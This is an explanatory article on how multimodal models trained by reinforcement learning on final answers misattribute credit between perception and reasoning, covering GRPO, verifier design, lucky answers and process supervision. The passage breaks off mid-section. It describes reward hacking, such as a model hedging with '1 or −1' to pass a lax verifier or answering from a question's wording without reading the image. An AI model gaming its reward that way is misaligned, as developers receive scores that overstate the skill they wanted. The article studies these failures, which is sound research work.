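# Reward Hacking and Reward Misattribution in Multimodal Models Trained on Final Answers

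## How multimodal models are trained on final answers

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, video or audio as input. Since early 2025, many developers have trained such models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program compares the answer with the answer key, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This has raised scores on visual mathematics and spatial questions. But the program checks only the final answer, so the score does not show whether a success or failure came from what the model read from the image, its reasoning, or a tool it called. Training can therefore credit the wrong part of a response (reward misattribution), and a model can learn to score higher without doing the task any better (reward hacking).

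### What a response contains

In a typical multimodal model, an encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A language model takes those vectors and the question and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for these models, lists Qwen-VL, InternVL and LLaVA among the open examples and GPT-4o and Gemini among the closed ones. In most of the work it covers, the models reason in plain text even though the question is about an image.

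A small example helps here. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, generated coordinate plots with labelled points. One plot has eight points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of whichever point has the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the right answer is −1. A good response might run like this:

- Perception: "The plot shows eight labelled points. The lowest one is K8, at (−1, −1)."
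- Reasoning: "The question wants the x-coordinate of the lowest point. That is the first number in K8's pair."
- Answer: "−1"

Perception is the part of a response that describes what is in the image, and reasoning is the part that draws conclusions from it. The border is a little fuzzy (calling K8 the lowest point already involves a comparison), and real responses often alternate between the two. To separate them, *Learning When to Look* (2025) had a model put tags around the visual descriptions in existing responses. In one example, the tagged text describes a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and the untagged text then turns to the Pythagorean theorem.

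*A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lists many things a model may have to report: simple objects such as points and axes, relations such as which lines are parallel or which values belong to which series in a chart, and quantities such as lengths, angles and units. An error in any of these carries over into the steps that depend on it. Some models also call tools partway through, to run code or process the image. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that decide for themselves when to do this. The tool call and its result then become part of the response.

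### Checking answers against a key

For chat assistants, developers had mostly based reinforcement learning rewards on human preferences. People compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they like. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training text-only models, replaced the reward model with a function that checks whether the answer is right, a method it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program could check.

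In this kind of training, a rollout is one complete response sampled from the model, and the verifier is the program or model that assigns the reward. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the version for images. The model receives an image and a question, then puts its reasoning between two tags and its answer in a box. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the boxed answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. In practice, verifiers need to be less strict. The one in *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch and Enabling Visual Alignment* (2026) allows a numerical tolerance. For object detection, the reward can depend on how much the predicted bounding box overlaps the true one.

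The usual reward has a second term, for layout:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{format}}$$

The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags, which lets the verifier find the answer. This term isn't always small, though people often describe it that way. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave the format and correctness terms equal weight, and so did Ye and colleagues. *Think-Capture* (2026) gives 0.5 for format and 1 for a correct answer. *SFT or RL?* (2025) has no separate format term, but the reward is 0 if the verifier can't extract an answer.

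Training on final answers is appealing because checking an answer takes very little computation, so a developer can do it millions of times. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that it also removes the need to collect human preferences and train a reward model. The check leaves little room for dispute, since a number either matches the answer key or doesn't. Training can exploit weaknesses in a learned reward model, which is why the DeepSeek team avoided such models for reasoning tasks. *Tulu 3* reports that on grade-school mathematics, verifiable rewards alone worked better than verifiable rewards combined with a reward model's scores.

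DeepSeek's own results were the strongest evidence that training on final answers works well for text-only mathematics. Its text model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition without worked solutions to imitate. The team deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

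### From one score to an update

The verifier produces one number per rollout. Training still has to turn that number into changes to the model, and most multimodal work does this with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. The steps are:

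1. Sample a group of $G$ rollouts for one image and question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16; the multimodal runs of Ye and colleagues used five, and the geometry study mentioned above used four.
2. Have the verifier assign each rollout a reward, $r_1$ to $r_G$.
3. Compute each rollout's advantage, the number that says how strongly training should raise or lower the probability of its words. With $\mu$ for the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, it is

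$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Assign $A_i$ to every token of rollout $i$.
5. Adjust the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

In full, the last step works with one quantity per token:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Training averages this over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, and adjusts the model to maximize the result. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the updated model gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$ divided by the probability it had when the model sampled it. To keep training stable, the clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio further than $\varepsilon$ from 1, and the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. More important for credit,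 $A$ has no token index, unlike $\rho$, so it is the same for every token in a rollout.

Suppose the model produces four rollouts for the K8 question, all of them correctly formatted, and the verifier scores only correctness.

| Rollout | Where it places K8 | What it does next | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1) | takes the x-coordinate | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | (−1, −1) | takes the y-coordinate by mistake | −1 | 1 | +1 |
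| C | (1, −1), a misreading | takes the x-coordinate | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | (−1, −1) | takes the x-coordinate but drops the minus sign | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for the two correct rollouts and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for the other two.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. The sentence in rollout D that correctly locates K8 gets −1, as does the rollout's incorrect ending. Rollout B's mix-up of the two coordinates gets the same +1 as rollout A's correct step. Tokens with the same advantage are pushed in the same direction, but the change in each token's probability also depends on how likely it was to begin with. Multimodal training adopted this method unchanged. *AutoRubric* (2025) describes the advantage as a signal shared across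 all tokens of a response.

Some of this misattribution evens out over many questions. Ye and colleagues made a twin of the K8 plot with the point at (6, −1), where rollout B's mistake would produce −1 instead of the correct answer, 6. A habit that fails on most training questions will eventually lose out, even if it gets lucky on one, but a habit that succeeds on most of them will persist whether or not it was intended.

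The size of an update also depends on how much the rewards within a group differ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, a single update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Two correct out of four gives 0.5, the largest possible value. Zero or four out of four gives 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. With groups of four, a question the model gets right 90% of the time therefore produces no learning in about two-thirds of groups. When only one of four rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage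 of +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each, so a single lucky guess on a hard question receives more credit than either correct answer did in the table.

Dr. GRPO, a popular variant, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would change the advantages in the table to +0.5 and −0.5. DAPO, another popular variant, discards groups in which all rollouts receive the same reward. Both still assign the same advantage to every part of a rollout.

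The formula also shows why the format term matters less than its weight suggests. Under the half-and-half reward of Ye and colleagues, the four rollouts above would earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. The format term cancels because every rollout has the right layout. It has an effect only when the layout varies within a group, and it can then favor wrong answers. For example, if all four answers are wrong and one is also missing its tags, the other three each get an advantage of +0.58.

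*OThink-MR1* (2025) tested format weights from 0 to 1 on a two-billion-parameter model learning geometry. Every non-zero weight beat zero on almost all measures, even though the model already formatted 99.7% of its answers correctly without the format term. The paper suggests that the term makes the training signal more robust, but this is a guess. Because the term cancels when answers share the same layout, any real benefit probably comes early in training, while the layout still varies.

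### From text models to multimodal ones

DeepSeek published its training recipe in January 2025, and within weeks researchers were trying to apply it to images. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) kept the reward almost unchanged, with one point for a correct answer and one for the correct format. It used GRPO on four GPUs to train a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with eight rollouts per question, on synthetic questions about depth, counting and spatial relations.

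Accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of similar skills on real photographs, rose from 31.38% to 59.47%. Much of that gain probably came from the model learning to produce readable answers. The starting model tended to write HTML code and scored 0.16% on depth questions, where choosing between two objects at random would score about 50%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, reached 57.84% with the same data, less than two points lower.

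The same team also started from a version of the model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Accuracy improved again, but the reasoning became short and generic. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Its reasoning included no observations of the picture, and the reward did not encourage it to include any.

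Other groups use supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. *Vision-R1* (2025) averaged 55.4% on three mathematics benchmarks this way, against 50.7% with reinforcement learning alone, and Yao and colleagues describe the two-stage order as typical for models that use tools. By the spring of 2025, the survey by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues listed more than forty multimodal models trained with reinforcement learning, most of them with GRPO. The list covers medical images, screen navigation, video and audio. More than a year later, *StructReward* (2026) observed that most methods still score responses mainly on whether the final answer is correct.

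### Outcome-only reward and process-level supervision

An outcome-only reward scores only the final answer, often with a small added term for format. Two rollouts that end in the same well-formed answer earn the same reward regardless of their reasoning, as rollouts A and B did. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) reports proven gains from this kind of training for multimodal models, but notes that it indicates little about whether the reasoning is based on the image.

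Process-level supervision is any training signal that scores an intermediate part of a response, such as a description of the image, a reasoning step or a tool call. It could reward rollout D for placing K8 correctly and penalize only the dropped minus sign.

*DeepSeekMath* already included a version of this for text, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Judging the steps requires information that an answer key lacks. The key for the K8 question contains only "−1", not the location of K8, so someone has to supply the location or train a model to estimate it. That brings back the labelling costs and exploitable reward models that answer checking had removed.

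## What reward misattribution is and how it differs from reward hacking

In the K8 example, rollout D located the point correctly but dropped a minus sign at the end, and training lowered the probability of both parts. Penalizing the correct part is an example of reward misattribution, which means giving reward or blame to a part of the response that did not cause the result. It happens when training blames a sound part of a failed response or credits a flawed part of a successful one.

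Rollout B is a case of misattribution, even though its mistake could be said to have caused the right answer. It took the wrong coordinate, and on that plot the y-coordinate did produce −1. But the correct step would have produced −1 too, and the mistake does not generally produce right answers.

*SLCA-GRPO* (2026) uses the term "credit misattribution" for text models that call tools, and one of its examples shows that scoring the intermediate steps doesn't always prevent it. The model had to compare the current stock prices of Apple and Microsoft. It should have requested both prices at once, but it made an unnecessary company search and then requested them one at a time. The reward included a separate score for tool use, which comes to about 0.65 out of 1 under the paper's weights. But the final summary was perfect, and standard GRPO merges the two scores into a single advantage, so the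 summary could outweigh the inefficient tool use and cause training to reinforce it.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without doing the intended task better. Formal definitions compare the reward used in training, $\tilde r$, with the true reward, $r^*$, which measures what the developer wants. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes a 2022 definition in which $\tilde r$ is hackable if there are two policies (for example, two versions of the model) that $\tilde r$ and $r^*$ rank in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a later definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires that the policy that maximizes $\tilde r$ do worse on $r^*$ than the policy that training started from or uses as a reference. The everyday sense is looser. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as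 an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which includes cases where the model's true performance stays the same.

All of these need a gap between $\tilde r$ and $r^*$, because if the two are identical, anything that raises one also raises the other. Misattribution can happen without a gap. Suppose a developer wants only correct answers to the coordinate questions, the answer key has no errors, and the verifier makes no mistakes. Reward hacking is then impossible, but rollout D's correct reading of K8 still gets an advantage of −1.

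Reward hacking can also happen without misattribution. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer box that contains the right number, and the model learns to write "1 or −1". Perfect credit assignment would make this worse, because it would put the reward on exactly the words that earned it. The developer needs a stricter verifier, which would do nothing for misattribution. Fixing misattribution takes either more information about the response or a different way of dividing up the reward.

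Whether there is a gap depends on what the task is. A model might answer a question about a picture from the wording alone, which is fine if the developer wants only correct answers. If the developer wants the model to read the picture, this is a visual shortcut and a case of reward hacking, even though the verifier marked every answer correctly. *AI Finds A Way* separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the training environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. A careless verifier is a flaw in the reward, while a question that a model can answer without its picture is closer to a gap in the environment.

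The two problems can also make each other worse. If a mistake that happens to earn reward on one question keeps earning it on others, the model learns to repeat it. The model is then reward hacking, because it earns reward without the intended reading or reasoning.

### The four cases

Perception and reasoning can each be sound or flawed, which gives four combinations. The table shows the usual result of each on the K8 question and, where there is one, a case that reaches the correct answer by luck.

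| Perception | Reasoning | Usual effect of the answer check | Lucky version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Right answer; both parts earn credit and deserve it | None needed |
| Sound | Flawed | Wrong answer; the sound perception receives blame (rollout D) | Takes the y-coordinate, also −1 (rollout B); the flawed reasoning earns credit |
| Flawed | Sound | Wrong answer; the sound reasoning receives blame (rollout C) | Reads K8 as (−1, −3), which is still the lowest point, and answers −1; the misreading earns credit |
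| Flawed | Flawed | Wrong answer; both parts receive blame and deserve it | Reads K8 as (−3, −1) and takes the y-coordinate; both mistakes earn credit |

An accurate verifier always passes a fully sound response, but it can also pass an unsound one, and when a response fails, the verdict doesn't show which part was at fault. In realistic examples from *V-Rubrics* (2026), an invented chart value, a forgotten constraint and an inconsistent inference all receive a reward of zero.

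In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on the failures. They warn that a model could unlearn correct perception because its later reasoning was wrong. They add that this is harder to fix than a reasoning error in a text-only model, because a checker can compare a step of text with the text before it but needs the image to check a description of it.

Lucky answers have been measured better, though only in text-only mathematics. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a response a flawed positive if its final answer matches the key but at least one step is logically invalid. They had three language models solve competition-style problems and used another model, Qwen3-32B, as a judge to look for invalid steps. It found at least one in 20% to 40% of the correct responses. These figures depend on the judge, and some of the others the team tested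 were too harsh, marking things like unsimplified fractions as errors. A judge that reads only text would also miss a misread image, so the same method could undercount lucky answers in multimodal models.

Ding and colleagues found lucky answers most often on problems that a model rarely solved, and argue that these answers help the model make progress before it can produce a complete solution. When the team penalized lucky answers as if they were wrong, scores on a mathematics competition rose more slowly at first but ended up higher.

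### From one ambiguous score to many

The case that training on final answers misattributes reward rests on a few premises:

1. The reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Training applies that one reward to both the perception and the reasoning.
3. Several combinations of sound and flawed parts can produce a right answer, and several can produce a wrong one.
4. Therefore, in any single rollout, credit can go to a flawed part and blame to a sound one.
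5. Collecting more rewards doesn't reveal which combinations produced them.

The first two premises describe the training method, and a developer can change either. *Beyond Where to Look* shows the second one in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. With $I$ for the image, $x$ for the question, $p$ for the perception text, $s$ for the reasoning text and $R$ for the reward, the basic form is

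$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(p\mid x,I)+\nabla\log\pi(s\mid p,x)\big)\big]$$

The two terms in the inner brackets adjust perception and reasoning, and the same $R$ multiplies both. The formula simplifies by leaving the image out of the reasoning term. A model can usually access the image while it reasons, so it can write a poor description and still get the answer right by using image details that it left out of the description.

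The third premise is stronger for some questions than for others. A blind guess on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 25% chance of being right. When the answer is a seven-digit number in a chart, getting it right is much better evidence that the model read the chart.

The fifth premise is the least obvious, since more data usually helps. Xiong, Xue and Lin (2026), in *Correcting What You Cannot See*, give a short proof of it. They call a perception sufficient if it contains enough visual information for the model to solve the question. This isn't quite the same as accurate: reading K8 as (−1, −3) is wrong, but it is sufficient for finding the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Let $q$ be the chance that the perception is sufficient, $\rho$ the chance of a right answer if it is, and $\varepsilon$ the chance of a right answer if it isn't. (These symbols have nothing to do with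 the $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ in the GRPO formula.) The overall success rate is

$$V = \rho q + \varepsilon(1-q)$$

If an insufficient perception almost never leads to a right answer, $\varepsilon$ is close to 0 and $V$ is close to $\rho q$. For any success rate $v$ between 0 and 1, and any $q$ from $v$ up to 1, setting $\rho = v/q$ gives the same $v$. The rewards are then coin flips that come up 1 with probability $v$. Their distribution depends only on the product $\rho q$, so no calculation on the rewards can recover $q$ and $\rho$ separately.

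Two questions with $\varepsilon = 0$ can both have a success rate of 20% for different reasons. One is hard to solve because the model gets from a sufficient perception to the right answer only 40% of the time ($\rho = 0.4$), though half of its perceptions are sufficient ($q = 0.5$). The other is hard to read because only a quarter of the model's perceptions are sufficient ($q = 0.25$), though a sufficient one leads to the right answer 80% of the time ($\rho = 0.8$).

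The 80% of rollouts that fail differ between the two questions, though. On the hard-to-solve question, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all rollouts have a sufficient perception but still fail. In these rollouts, which make up 37.5% of the failures, the reward penalizes a sufficient perception. On the hard-to-read question, this happens in only 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of all rollouts, or 6.25% of the failures. The hard-to-solve question calls for better reasoning and the hard-to-read question for better perception, but the rewards look the same.

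More rollouts only make the 20% estimate more precise. The standard error is about 14 percentage points with eight rollouts and about 1.4 with 800, but we can't distinguish $q$ from $\rho$ in either case.

If guessing from an insufficient perception gives the right answer to the hard-to-solve question 25% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.25$), the success rate rises to 0.2 + 0.125 = 32.5%. Of the rewarded answers, 0.125/0.325 = 38.5% then rest on an insufficient perception.

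The proposition is somewhat narrower than it sounds. In ordinary GRPO, each rollout has its own perception followed by one line of reasoning. Xiong and colleagues fix a perception, sample several lines of reasoning from it, and call their average reward the Perception Success Rate. A low rate for one perception is ambiguous, since the perception may be poor or the question hard. But $\rho$ is the same for every perception of the same question, so with $\varepsilon$ near 0, the ratio of two perceptions' success rates equals the ratio of their values of $q$. If one reading of a plot leads to the right answer 40% of the time and another never does, the first is evidently better.

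This could even distinguish the two example questions. Suppose each written perception is either sufficient or not. On the hard-to-solve question, half the perceptions would lead to a correct answer 40% of the time, and the rest never would. On the hard-to-read question, a quarter would lead to a correct answer 80% of the time, and the rest never would. These patterns would be easy to tell apart with enough lines of reasoning per perception. So the proposition applies fully to ordinary rollouts and to questions where all perceptions have similarly low success rates. In those cases, the missing information has to come from something other than the reward. The distillation method of Xiong and colleagues uses disagreement with a stronger teacher model.

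### What averaging can fix

The main objection is that training can work without identifying which part of each rollout was at fault. If sufficient perceptions lead to right answers more often than insufficient ones do, they will have a higher average advantage. Over thousands of updates, misplaced credit and blame would then be noise that mostly cancels out.

In the model above, this is correct as long as $\rho$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The average reward is $\rho$ with a sufficient perception and $\varepsilon$ with an insufficient one, so the gap is $\rho - \varepsilon$. In a large group, the average advantages are

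$$\frac{(1-q)(\rho-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{-q(\rho-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}$$

for sufficient and insufficient perceptions respectively, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. On the hard-to-solve question with no lucky guesses, $\sigma$ is 0.4. A rollout with a sufficient perception gets +2 the 40% of the time that it succeeds and −0.5 the other 60%, for an average of +0.5. The perception receives blame more often than credit, but the credit is larger.

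| Question | $q$ | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Share of failures with a sufficient perception | Share of rewarded answers with an insufficient perception | Average advantage, sufficient / insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.25% | 0% | +1.5 / −0.5 |
| Hard to solve | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 37.5% | 0% | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| Hard to solve, some lucky guesses | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 44.4% | 38.5% | +0.16 / −0.16 |
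| Hard to solve, guessing as good as looking | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 0 / 0 |

As guessing improves, training encourages good perception less, and it stops doing so when guessing earns as much reward as using the image. If guessing earns more, training discourages good perception. That could happen on a question where working from the image is difficult but the most common answer is usually right.

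Weak reasoning also deprives perception of a training signal. Suppose $q$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\rho$ is only 0.05. Looking still earns a higher average reward than guessing, but the success rate is 2.5%, and about 82% of groups of eight rollouts contain no right answer. The model learns nothing from those groups, however good its perceptions were.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the same result for the reasoning of text models. If correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to lead to a right answer, and the group of sampled responses is large, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average. They grant that the first condition can fail when a bias from the model's earlier training happens to give right answers, and that reinforcement learning can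 then strengthen the bias.

Their experiments support the averaging argument, with a qualification. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained on final answers with its base model, and counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct. On two recent mathematics competitions, the trained model stayed ahead even when each model had up to 1,024 attempts per problem, so training on final answers improved the reasoning. But when the team reran the training, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose slowly. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

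Ding and colleagues found less improvement. In their run with a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose steadily while flawed positives stayed at around 30% of the correct responses. The two teams used different models and judges, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is real. One reason flaws persist is that under GRPO, a group with only right answers produces no learning, however many of them were lucky. Averaging therefore stops working on a question once its answers become reliable, which can happen well before the reasoning is reliable.

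*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more evidence that training on a final score can teach a model something about the steps. It trained language models to judge responses, rewarding them only for the final judgment, and then tested whether they could find the first error. On responses from agents that use tools, accuracy rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that reason at length, and by 2.5 for one that doesn't. The gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that checking a mathematical answer usually means checking each step, while an agent often fails because it left out an action or a piece of evidence. Misread images probably include both kinds of error, since a description can give a wrong coordinate, which a judge can find in the text, or omit a detail, which a judge can't find there.

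### The theory of outcome and process supervision

Averaging may push in the right direction and still need far more data than feedback on each step would. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain assumptions it doesn't. In their setting, a response is a series of steps, each with its own reward. Process supervision reveals every step's reward and outcome supervision reveals only the total. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals, fills them in, and then runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. The error in a policy's estimated value is at most about

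$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of responses in the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ the allowed probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so.

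The proof shows that when the data include many routes to the same state, errors in the step rewards can't cancel, with one step too high and another too low, and leave all the totals correct. What follows the state doesn't depend on how the response got there, so if the estimated rewards before it varied incorrectly between routes, some of the totals would be wrong.

Language models don't fit this well. When each token is a step, the state is all the text so far, so only one route leads to any state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that the coverage condition then essentially requires covering entire responses, which can be exponentially more demanding. A coarser definition of a state might help. Differently worded perceptions that report the same coordinates could count as one state, provided nothing else in the text or the image affects the reasoning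 that follows.

A more basic mismatch is that the theorem treats the outcome reward as the sum of the true step rewards, so a bad step lowers it unless something else compensates, whereas an answer check gives a lucky answer full marks. One could still write the answer check as a sum by assigning the whole score to the final step and zero to the others. But the theorem would then apply only to getting right answers, and would not guarantee that the perception behind them was sound. That is fine for a developer who wants only right answers. If the developer also wants the model to read the image, process supervision provides information that the outcome reward doesn't contain.

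The other assumptions are that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data come from a fixed policy, whereas GRPO collects new rollouts as the model changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to data collected during training. Under a similar coverage condition, outcome supervision needs roughly $H$ times as much data as process supervision. Without relying on that condition, the gap can be much larger. The paper constructs two-step problems with $d$ unknown parameters, where the data required grows with $d^2$ under process supervision and exponentially in $d$ under outcome supervision. These are worst cases built for the proof, and there's no particular reason to think that image questions resemble them, even though perception followed by reasoning also has two steps.

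"Little harder" can still mean many more rollouts to pay for, because the theorem ignores factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. In the bound above, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyzes a verifier that has to work out which of $n$ steps went wrong from the final answer alone, and finds that it needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as one with feedback on each step. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The paper notes that its measured ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues.

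Jia and colleagues also consider a developer who can restart the model from the middle of a response and see how often it succeeds from there. A step's advantage is how much higher or lower the expected reward is after that step than after an average step at the same point. They prove that the advantage is a valid process reward, meaning that the policy that maximizes it is also the best policy for the original task. Using the expected reward after the step, without subtracting the average, can lead to a worse policy. For a multimodal model, using the advantage would mean sampling several lines of reasoning from each perception and comparing that perception's success rate with the average for the same question.

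## Whether answer-only training improves seeing or reasoning

In the simple model above, training on final answers can improve both perception and reasoning, but the theory doesn't determine which improves more in practice. Measuring that requires separate scores for perception and reasoning.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, used two puzzles for which a program can check both seeing and reasoning. In graph coloring, the model sees a drawing of seven to nine linked nodes and has to color them with as few colors as possible so that no two linked nodes match. In Sudoku, it has to complete a partly filled grid of handwritten digits. The team generated each puzzle as text and then drew it, so it had a perfect transcript of every image (the list of links, or the grid). The model first transcribes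 the image, then reasons from its transcript.

The team counted perception as correct only if the model's transcript matched the true one exactly. To score reasoning, they gave the model the true transcript, had it reason again from there, and checked that answer. Checking the reasoning against the model's own transcript would have favored a model that misreads hard puzzles as easy ones.

Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B both went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on 16,000 puzzles, with a reward for the final answer only. The team started reinforcement learning from versions whose perception and reasoning were about equally accurate. Reasoning improved more than perception in all four combinations of model and puzzle type. On graph coloring, Qwen's accuracy after training was 31.0% for reasoning, 22.6% for perception and 18.8% for final answers.

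### Too few words, or the wrong reward

One possible cause is that the transcript is short. It makes up only 2.2% of the tokens in a graph-coloring response, and 1.5% after reinforcement learning. Training averages over tokens, so perception has little weight. In supervised fine-tuning, giving the transcript more weight raised final accuracy by 10.0 to 13.8 points.

The same remedy failed in reinforcement learning. The team averaged the GRPO objective separately over perception and reasoning tokens, then combined the two averages with a chosen weight on perception. These are the results for Qwen on graph coloring, in percent:

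| Weight on perception | Final answer | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 18.8 | 22.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 29.8 |
| 0.2 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 18.8 |

Giving perception more weight in training made it worse, which makes sense if the problem is misattribution. In supervised fine-tuning, the target transcript is always correct, so extra weight always pushes the model toward a correct transcript. GRPO can penalize a good transcript when the final answer is wrong and reward a bad one when the answer is right, and extra weight amplifies these errors too.

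This test is fairly rough, though. When perception is 2.2% of the tokens, a weight of 0.1 multiplies its advantages by about 4.5, and a weight of 0.5 multiplies them by about 23, so some of the damage may just come from unstable training. Perception's share of the tokens is also smaller here than usual. *Credit Where It's Due* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 15% of the tokens in multimodal reasoning depend strongly on the image, judging by the model's attention.

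The other possible cause is that the reward correlates more strongly with correct reasoning than with correct perception. Wu and colleagues sampled 2,500 rollouts in each setting and found that the correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 for reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 for perception. They conclude that this difference is the main reason perception lags.

Those numbers probably overstate the gap. For this comparison, the team had to score reasoning against the model's own transcript because a single rollout doesn't include a second attempt that starts from the true transcript. The reasoning score therefore depends partly on perception. If the model misreads a Sudoku clue, the resulting grid usually has no valid solution, so any reasoning from it will fail.

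The perception score, however, is very strict. A transcript that misses one link can still lead to a valid coloring, and the model can look back at the image while it reasons. In the run with a weight of 0.5, 13.2% of final answers but only 2.2% of transcripts were correct, so at least 83% of the correct answers followed an incorrect transcript. The reward is therefore a poor guide to exact transcription, though it may be a better guide to whether the model saw enough to solve the puzzle.

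### Adding a reward for perception

To test the reward explanation directly, the team changed the reward to

$$R_\alpha = \alpha\,a_p + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

where $a_p$ is 1 for a correct transcript, $a$ is 1 for a correct final answer, and both are otherwise 0. It tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1. The table gives final-answer accuracy in percent, using the best of those values in each setting.

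| Setting | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | With perception reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, graph coloring | 10.2 | 18.8 | 22.4 | +3.6 |
| InternVL, graph coloring | 15.8 | 20.6 | 22.6 | +2.0 |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 18.4 | 50.6 | 56.6 | +6.0 |
| InternVL, Sudoku | 14.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 | −1.6 |

Three settings improved and one got worse, but most of these differences are small compared with the noise. The team ran nearly everything once, but it repeated one Sudoku setting five times and got an average of 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0. If the other settings vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Only the 6-point gain is well above that, and choosing the best of several values of $\alpha$ inflates it.

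With the perception reward, a larger $\alpha$ generally improved perception but weakened reasoning. For Qwen on graph coloring with $\alpha$ at 0.5, perception rose from 22.6% to 25.4%, while reasoning fell from 31.0% to 30.0%.

Most real images don't come with a perfect transcript, so the team looked for substitutes:

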